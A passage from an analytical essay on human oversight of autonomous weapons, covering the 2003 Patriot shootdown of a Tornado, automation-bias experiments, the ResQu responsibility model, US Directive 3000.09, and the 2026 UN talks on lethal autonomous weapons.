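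The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to a base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that a Patriot missile destroyed it shortly before 3 a.m. local time and killed both men on board. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement for self-defence and had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The inquiry found no single cause, but one contributory factor was the failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have marked it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally.

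A thread on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, reproduces more of the inquiry's findings. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also blamed rules of engagement too weak to protect friendly aircraft, and it examined training that had taught crews to react quickly and engage early. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" but connects this with its communications equipment, so the phrase seems to mean that the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself.

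The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The problem was old, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that it had never received enough support for a robust fix.

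A larger role for the crew would have helped the Tornado only if the crew had also had better information. The British findings do not suggest that the crew lacked the power to hold fire. The system had misclassified the aircraft, they had no friendly signal, and they believed a missile was heading for their radar, so they had strong reason not to wait. Narrower classification criteria in the computer would probably have prevented the shootdown without requiring better judgement from anyone.

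### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

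*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

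Among participants with an AI adviser, those least familiar with AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those moderately familiar and 16 per cent for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. However, their measure counts every change of answer, including changes that corrected a mistake, so it does not show how often people were wrong to rely on the machine. Participants had also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

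Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and this time separated right advice from wrong. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, which showed enough for participants to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

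The cadets also responded more to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it had not, whereas the civilians made almost no distinction. This result is encouraging for training operators, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, had volunteered for the study and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

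Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The figure looks inflated, probably because it includes trials in which participants answered correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials they report roughly matches the total for all AI advice on the easier pictures. The advice was right in about half of those trials, so a 45 per cent rate would mean that participants rejected nine in ten correct recommendations.

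In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated decisions about lethal force and received random feedback from an AI adviser. The feedback lowered their accuracy by about 20 per cent in both experiments. Participants were less willing to change their identification from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally, which suggests that people resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

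Real operators may do worse than these participants. In the aircraft experiments, people gave an answer before they received any advice, whereas an operator may see the machine's label from the start. Errors of omission are the greater danger with a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it, but these experiments could not measure them because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

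More reliable machines may add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a weapon select targets correctly 500 times has good reason to trust it the next time but has had no practice in catching its mistakes.

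### Measuring the operator's contribution

If an operator approves nearly everything a weapon proposes, one may doubt that she contributes anything. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on her contribution. For a weapon that classifies objects and an operator who decides whether to attack them, they define the human share of causal responsibility as

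Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's classification of the object. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know how the machine classified the object. The human share is 0 if no uncertainty remains and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

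Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets. An operator who always follows the label has a share of 0. Another operator departs from the label one time in ten, equally often for objects labelled as targets and for the rest. Half of all objects still come under attack, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47, so her share is 47 per cent. If she departed from the label only one time in a hundred, her share would be 8 per cent.

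The measure shows how much influence an operator has, but not how good that influence is. An operator who ignored the machine and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. A low share does not prove automation bias, because it is sensible to defer to a machine that is better at the task.

To predict the human share, Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has independent information about the object. The predicted share depends mainly on the sensitivity of the operator and the machine, meaning how well each can distinguish targets from other objects. If both are highly and equally sensitive, the human share is 40 to 60 per cent. It falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive.

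An operator has a larger share when she weighs the consequences differently from the machine's designers. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share can rise from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the two apply very different thresholds for attack. For example, an operator who considers a civilian death much worse than a lost target may reasonably overrule a machine that recognises objects better than she does.

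The model does not include time, so it gives the same result for a weapon that waits for approval and for one that fires unless the operator stops it. These are very different when she has 12 seconds. The model also assumes that the operator has independent information, which is optimistic because she may have only the weapon's own video. It still supports a practical recommendation to give operators information that the weapon lacks, such as a second camera view or a report from soldiers near the target.

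### Lavender and the speed of approval

The dispute over quick approval has centred on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to recommend targets. Lavender is therefore a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, but it is relevant because human approval is supposed to catch its mistakes. The best-known claim is that officers approved each recommendation in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that its analysts examine targets independently.

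Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If officers had only seconds, they needed more time or fewer cases. If commanders set the confidence level too low, an officer could spend an hour on a recommendation, apply the standard correctly and still approve a wrong target. A commander who sets the level at 90 per cent accepts that as many as one in ten recommendations may be wrong, even if the software estimates its confidence accurately, and better training for officers would not change that. The time spent on a check also does not establish how good it was. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a colleague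 has completed a thorough file, but not to weigh the evidence that a man belongs to an armed group.

American forces use the Maven Smart System to speed up targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, it allowed a 20-person unit to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Many of the support staff in 2003 were presumably doing routine work, but some of them might have noticed a mistake. An army that reduces its staff this much needs to find out which checks it has lost.

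### Is human approval only a formality?

Sceptics think approval becomes a formality as machines improve. Douer and Meyer warn that armed forces may keep people in the loop merely to satisfy regulations, even though they have no real effect on the result. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poor at watching a screen for long periods when little happens, and that they lose the expertise to oversee a machine once it does most of the work.

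The West Point results are the best evidence on the other side, since the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice. Interfaces can help too. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tested a display that used an eye tracker to guide a commander's attention during simulated drone missions, and participants performed better with it. The sample was small and most participants were students with military training, and the display cannot help a commander who is looking elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs which make people verify a machine's output independently. In one such design, the operator would classify an object before seeing the machine's label. Explanations from the machine are a less reliable remedy, because some increase misplaced trust.

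Training and interfaces can make an operator quicker and more critical, but they cannot give her information that no sensor has collected or save her much time when she has only 12 seconds. Her approval can be real control when she deals with one weapon, sees the target through a separate sensor and has a minute to decide. It is likely to be a formality when ten munitions are in a final dive, though none of these experiments tested anything like that. Orders can also undo good training. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army may instruct its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error would be the organisation's and not the operator's.

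### What an army would have to measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the presence of an operator does not by itself show that oversight works. They developed their framework after a 2025 seminar and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on weapons. An army could still use their five preconditions to decide what to measure in the case of the munition and the ambulance.

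| Precondition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Video delay, and how often the picture shows the ambulance in time |
| The operator detects it | The share of ambulances she notices, by number of munitions and hours on shift |
| She interprets it correctly | The share of correct decisions to abort or continue, especially when the software is wrong |
| She is able to act | Whether she may abort alone, and how often she does so under pressure from a commander |
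| The intervention is feasible | The share of abort commands that arrive and divert the munition in time, with and without jamming |

The army would also need to measure the operator's overall effect. It could run the same simulated attacks with and without an operator, then compare the number of wrong strikes and the number of real targets lost. It would need both numbers because it would be unlikely to keep an operator who prevented most of the wrong strikes but also aborted half of the right ones.

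Errors in these tests would have to be about as rare as in real use, because operators who expect a mistake every few minutes will watch more closely than they would in war. So if the software picks a wrong target once in 200 attacks, an army needs about 6,000 simulated attacks to see how operators respond to 30 errors. That is feasible in a simulator with many crews, and much cheaper than 6,000 live trials.

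Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be impossible where many machines interact, and that such systems may also need limits set before deployment. If the tests showed that operators could stop only a few of the wrong strikes by a group of munitions, commanders would have to rely on narrow limits on target, area and time, or not launch the group.

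## What do national and international rules require?

Tests of weapons and their operators are expensive, and an army at war has reasons to skip them. Rules can require it to test its weapons, limit their use and ask for approval before deploying them. International law already requires most states to review new weapons, and the United States has an approval procedure specifically for autonomous ones. In 2026, states agreed on the outline of further rules, but not on whether they should be legally binding.

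Most of the existing rules apply before deployment, and governments usually judge their own compliance.

### The weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A country that imports an attack drone has this duty too, and cannot simply rely on the exporting government's review, because the two countries may have signed different treaties.

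Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Autonomy matters mainly to the last question. A rifle fires where the soldier points it, but an autonomous weapon's accuracy depends on its software, its target profile and its surroundings. A munition that homes in on military radar may be easy to direct on an empty coast, while one that identifies targets by the outline of a lorry may be impossible to direct lawfully in a town. A sensible review would therefore approve an autonomous weapon only for stated conditions, which commanders would then need to receive, for example in the rules of engagement.

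Article 36 does not specify who in a government should conduct the review or what evidence they need, and it does not require the state to publish the result. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but only a small minority have disclosed a formal procedure. One of these is the Netherlands, where a standing committee advises the defence minister on whether new weapons comply with international law.

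In the road-clearing example from Verdiesen, a committee reviews the drone again after engineers correct its software. Article 36 does not define "new", so it is unclear when a state must repeat a review. Ukrainian companies retrain their recognition models often, and lawyers could not keep up if every retrained model counted as a new weapon. But if none did, an army could obtain approval for one model and use another in combat.

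New data can have the same effect without any change to the program. For example, a crew might load a target profile for lorries into a munition that reviewers had approved for attacks on radar stations. A workable rule would let engineers install corrections and new maps after a technical test. The weapon would return to the reviewers if a change added a class of target, a type of terrain or a sensor, or if the new version misclassified more civilian objects in a fixed test.

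### The American directive

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Autonomous weapons are also subject to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

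This standard is flexible because the directive sets no minimum level of judgement and requires judgement over the use of force in general, not over each target. A commander who decides to send a weapon after armoured vehicles in a certain valley has exercised that judgement, even if nobody approves each vehicle as a target.

The directive's other requirements are more specific. Realistic tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch it on and off by clear procedures. But the directive gives no maximum failure rate, so two programmes could run very different numbers of trials and both claim to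 have tested realistically.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings become substantially different from those the officials considered. This requirement is clearer than Article 36, although someone must still decide what counts as substantial.

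Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are also exempt if they do not select people as targets. This last exemption has a good practical reason, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But a system like the Patriot would probably qualify, and in 2003 Patriot batteries supervised by their crews killed three allied aircrew. The exemption removes the senior review from weapons whose operators have very little time to catch errors.

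Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must also not select new targets for themselves if they lose their communications link, but autonomous weapons may continue to select targets within their approved limits.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior officials' wider review of whether a weapon is ready in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. An army is most likely to ask for a waiver in wartime, when it also has the least time to test the weapon for faults.

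### Testing staff and suppliers

Enforcing the directive depends partly on people who can check that programmes meet its requirements. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' weapon tests and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The order did not change the directive's testing requirements, but it left fewer people outside the services to judge whether tests were realistic.

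That March, American newspapers had reported that the Pentagon also planned to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studied how to reduce harm to civilians. Losing that kind of work can affect later operations. Before the Hawija attack, for example, nobody had systematically analysed earlier strikes on bomb factories.

Companies can also set their own limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, an American AI company, allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

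A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a contract can rule out a use that Directive 3000.09 would allow. But the strength of that limit depends on the supplier's bargaining position, because an army can often buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions. The public also has little say in which uses a company permits.

### Does the Pentagon's software procedure cover oversight?

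Officials who buy military software must turn general principles into plans and contracts. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, gives officials enough guidance to do this.

They invented two programmes and traced both through the pathway's planning phase, in which staff write strategies for matters such as testing, security and support. One programme used machine learning to combine images, radar data and intelligence reports into target recommendations, which a human operator could accept or refuse. The other used conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. It was included to help distinguish problems specific to artificial intelligence from weaknesses that would affect any software.

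For each of five concerns, one analyst looked for guidance in the pathway's own instruction and in related policies. The rating was "explicit" if the policies gave direct instructions, "partial" if they were relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if they offered nothing meaningful. The targeting programme received these ratings:

| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
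| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific guidance is in supplementary documents that staff may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Support after fielding | Partial | No fixed triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
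| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated planning document or review point |

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI call for accountability, limits on use and ways for people to intervene. But Lugo and Davis rated human oversight as partial because the pathway's core instruction does not require a programme to produce anything or pass any check based on these principles. A programme could finish planning without anyone checking that the operator will be able to override the system. The flight-planning programme did not have this problem, because its users could check a proposed route against known inputs such as fuel, weight and weather.

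The finding is plausible, but the author with experience of defence procurement made the primary coding decisions alone, so the study cannot show whether another expert would have agreed. The boundary between the ratings is also uncertain. The same author rated testing "explicit" because supplementary guidance filled the gaps in the core instruction, but considered the supplementary guidance on human oversight too general.

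The rating may be too harsh for autonomous weapons. The study's list of governing documents omits Directive 3000.09, whose two senior reviews are the kind of checkpoint that Lugo and Davis find missing. Their targeting programme probably would not have needed those reviews anyway, since it only recommended targets. The finding therefore fits decision-support software better than autonomous weapons.

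The rating for support after fielding may be too generous because it relies partly on a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on buying AI. That memorandum does not apply to national security systems, which include weapons.

The weakness in traceability matters most for accountability. Without a record that links a release to its training data and model, investigators might be unable to tell whether a software attack, corrupted training data or a compromised model caused a wrong strike. This technical accountability gap would have begun years before the strike. Lugo and Davis also warn that staff may treat a substantially changed model as an ordinary software update, which would undermine a weapon review in the same way.

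They recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway, with required documents and review points for human oversight. That would help only if the reviewers could reject a poor plan. Dutch forces had to report each use of a weapon afterward, but the report on Hawija was incomplete.

### What the UN experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of experts from its member governments spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

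Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can together identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the system's operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the experts understood this to depend on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A ship's gun designed to shoot down missiles would therefore seem to be included if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

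In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that people have chosen. If a commander sends a weapon after armoured vehicles in general and it picks the individual vehicles, the characterisation covers it. If she has identified a particular column of six vehicles, the weapon may fall outside the characterisation, even though it decides which of the six to hit. This distinction is sensible because people can examine a particular column before the attack. But the weapon must then stay with that column, and it could still confuse the column with a similar group.

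It is also unclear which equipment the word "combination" covers. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Under that wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, since the battery could fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording means the same. The post casts doubt on this, because in a military network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may attack, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. If the new wording is broader, states might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

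Reviewing a weapon together with the sensors and software it connects to would be much harder, but a narrower review could miss the cause of a wrong strike. If a munition follows coordinates from a distant sensor that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, reviewers who examined only the munition would not find the fault. Reviewers could test the types of sensor and software the weapon may use, and forbid other connections until someone has tested them too.

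A week later, In den Bosch summarised the rest of the report at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is another automatic transcript, this time of that meeting. The table matches the elements in his summary, and the legal reviews that Türkiye mentioned in the final session, to Verdiesen's blocks. The match is approximate because the experts did not use her framework.

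| Element | Blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of war apply, including related prohibitions and restrictions | 1, 4 | Who decides that a weapon cannot comply |
| States conduct legal reviews | 1 | Whether anyone checks the review |
| Control and human judgement ensure compliance with the law | 4, 5 | Whether a person must be able to intervene after launch |
| The weapon's use and expected effects can be understood in different circumstances | 4, 7 | What evidence of this is sufficient |
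| Measures reduce risk at different stages of the weapon's life | 1, 7, 8 | How much testing and training a weapon and its crew need |
| Further measures concern responsibility and accountability | 3, 6 | Which forum can demand an account |

The fourth element supports limits on target, time and area, since a commander can predict the effects of a narrower search more easily. But the summary gives no figures, and two armies might disagree about whether a weapon's effects are predictable.

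The summary contains nothing that clearly belongs in block 2 (independent oversight during use) or block 9 (which requires people to be able to verify the weapon's output and the processes behind it). Without block 9, an investigator may have the right to ask why a weapon attacked a vehicle but lack the data to check the answer. Some participants thought the final text was weaker than it could have been. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text does not fully reflect the progress the experts had made. Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

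The wording on human control changed too. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final session, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment". On a strict reading, the later phrase requires human judgement but not necessarily human control.

RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. If it applied to every individual target, that requirement would have ruled out most autonomous weapons as defined here. It demanded much more than a general reference to human judgement, and states developing such weapons unsurprisingly resisted it.

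The experts' position on accountability has been fairly stable. Verdiesen quotes their 2018 principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the same idea in the March 2026 draft. The principle prevents a government from blaming the software, but it does not create a forum with the power to question the people who remain responsible.

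Even the report's stronger wording may not create new duties. Before the experts adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraphs using the word "must" only reflect obligations each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph on legal reviews does not extend Article 36 to it. It also denied that the report requires constant direct human control or requires states to share source code or training data. A state could show its source code to its own inspectors without revealing it to rivals, but Türkiye did not mention that possibility.

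### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists seven states that had asked for formal negotiations on a binding instrument: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable. But the Convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the rules.

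*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Supporters gave up the word "protocol" on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both expressions were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

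Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but he mentions only Russian objections when describing the last hours. According to a Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine, diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberate delay and said the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept. The evidence that the United States weakened the September text is stronger than the evidence that it blocked the November mandate. Still, the United States opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules and reportedly suggested taking five years to agree on one.

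The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and must recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. According to A News, the instrument will cover how to apply the existing laws of war to autonomous weapons, and other possible measures. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's view that the work will clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

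Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told A News and other reporters that the mandate was a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement remained possible. The mandate does leave that option open, but states must argue again in 2028 about whether to work towards legal obligations. The earlier proposal to negotiate a binding protocol would have settled that question, although any party could still have blocked the resulting treaty.

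### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that goes further than the experts' report. In its working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The proposal would also limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house occupied by fighters can be a lawful target, but only because of its present use, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict.

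These proposals fit the technical evidence fairly well, because software can recognise a tank more reliably than it can tell whether a person is fighting or surrendering. They would not remove every danger, since a tank's crew can also surrender. They also have a military drawback, because an army could not use an autonomous weapon against infantry even where there are no civilians.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots made a broader case in a joint statement before the conference, warning of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and argued that states should act before these weapons become established in military practice. This concern is reasonable because an army that has bought thousands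 of weapons and trained its crews to use them has more to lose from a ban.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules, many different national approaches could undermine the application of international law. It thought the September text fell well short of its hopes, but it also thought another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. National approaches already differ. For example, the Netherlands and the United States define autonomous weapons differently.

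Some governments also want a treaty to close gaps in accountability. According to In den Bosch, as reported by Al-Monitor (2026), they argue that the laws of war bind states and individuals but not machines. That alone is a weak reason, because a new treaty would not bind machines either. A treaty could help by requiring states to keep records, investigate wrong strikes and give a particular body the power to demand explanations. Whether commanders would be criminally responsible is a separate question.

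Support has grown, although the published totals measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a statement by 42 countries in September 2025 that called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, and counts more than 70 supporting countries a year later. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the Review Conference. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A government can vote for a resolution without accepting limits on its own weapons, so this last figure probably overstates how many would join a strict treaty.

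### The case against a treaty

Russia said at the September preparatory meeting that the existing laws of war fully apply to weapons with AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It added that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm war causes. Russia accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

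The first claim is largely correct, and supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies. An attack on civilians is unlawful whether a person or a machine selects them. But general rules do not specify how large an area a weapon may search, how often it may be wrong or what records it must keep. The record of Article 36 also suggests that states can accept a general duty for decades without establishing a procedure to carry it out. This weakens the argument that existing rules suffice, though states could also fail to carry out a new treaty if it had no system of inspection.

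Russia's claim about reducing harm resembles Arkin's argument for his ethical governor. Both lack evidence comparing the mistakes that soldiers and machines make in similar conditions. Even if such evidence favoured some machines, rules could allow those weapons and prohibit the rest.

Türkiye objected to a treaty more directly, telling the experts that their work should not become the basis of a legally binding instrument and should remain a framework that records where states agree. It also wanted to protect legitimate research and industry. Clear rules could help industry, because manufacturers would know which weapons they will be able to sell. But detailed technical rules could quickly become outdated or prevent improvements that would make a weapon safer. A treaty could avoid some of these problems by setting duties, such as testing each new version, and leaving the test methods to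 documents that are easier to revise.

Reuters reports that the United States prefers national guidelines and wanted the September text to be flexible about how people exercise judgement. One such guideline, Directive 3000.09, is more detailed than anything the UN experts agreed, and the Pentagon can revise it without asking 127 other parties. But this also means the Pentagon can relax it, waive parts of it or cut the staff who check the tests, and other countries have no right to object.

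The positions of some other governments are less clear. According to the Guardian's report, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. In its September statement, Britain praised the experts' report and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not reject a treaty. The Guardian's report also lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to, whereas China asked in its September statement only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

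States that want binding rules could negotiate them through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent for working outside the Convention, which had produced only partial restrictions on mines. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and since 2025 five of Russia's neighbours have left. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set clear obligations and discourage some sales, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join. Rules agreed by consensus could include those countries, but only on terms each of them accepts.

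## Could an outside body monitor weapons in use?

The UN experts' text, as their chair summarised it, does not clearly provide for independent oversight while a weapon is in use. Verdiesen proposes filling this gap in block 2 with the Glass Box, a method for checking an AI system from the outside. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) devised it in *Governance by Glass-Box* for software whose workings outsiders often cannot inspect, and illustrated it with a system that decides on mortgages. They point out that human decisions can be opaque too, but that audits, contracts and monitoring still make it possible to hold people to account.

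The method can establish whether a drone stayed inside its boundary, but it is much less useful for establishing whether the drone attacked the right person. In Verdiesen's version, nobody checks anything during the flight.

### From lawfulness to a boundary

The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn an abstract value into norms that require or forbid certain conduct, and then turn those norms into testable requirements. In the observation stage, they test whether the system's inputs and outputs meet those requirements. Verdiesen adds a review after deployment, in which a forum questions the people responsible and passes its findings to whoever prepares the next deployment.

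*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) adapts the method to drones. It treats lawfulness as a basic value for any flight and gives flight rules, such as keeping away from airports, as an example of what lawfulness requires. The chain below follows that example, but the distance in it is illustrative.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
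| Value | The flight is lawful. |
| General norm | The drone obeys the flight rules. |
| Specific norm | It stays away from the airport. |
| Requirement | Every recorded position is at least 5 kilometres from the runway. |

A relation of the form "X counts as Y in context C" connects each level to the one above it. On this flight, keeping 5 kilometres from the runway counts as staying away from the airport. At a larger airport the distance might be 8 kilometres, and air traffic controllers might let a rescue drone fly much closer. People must therefore repeat the interpretation for each new context. Verdiesen and colleagues regard this as a form of human oversight because it obliges the organisation to consider the risks of each deployment. But busy staff could copy the norms from the last mission.

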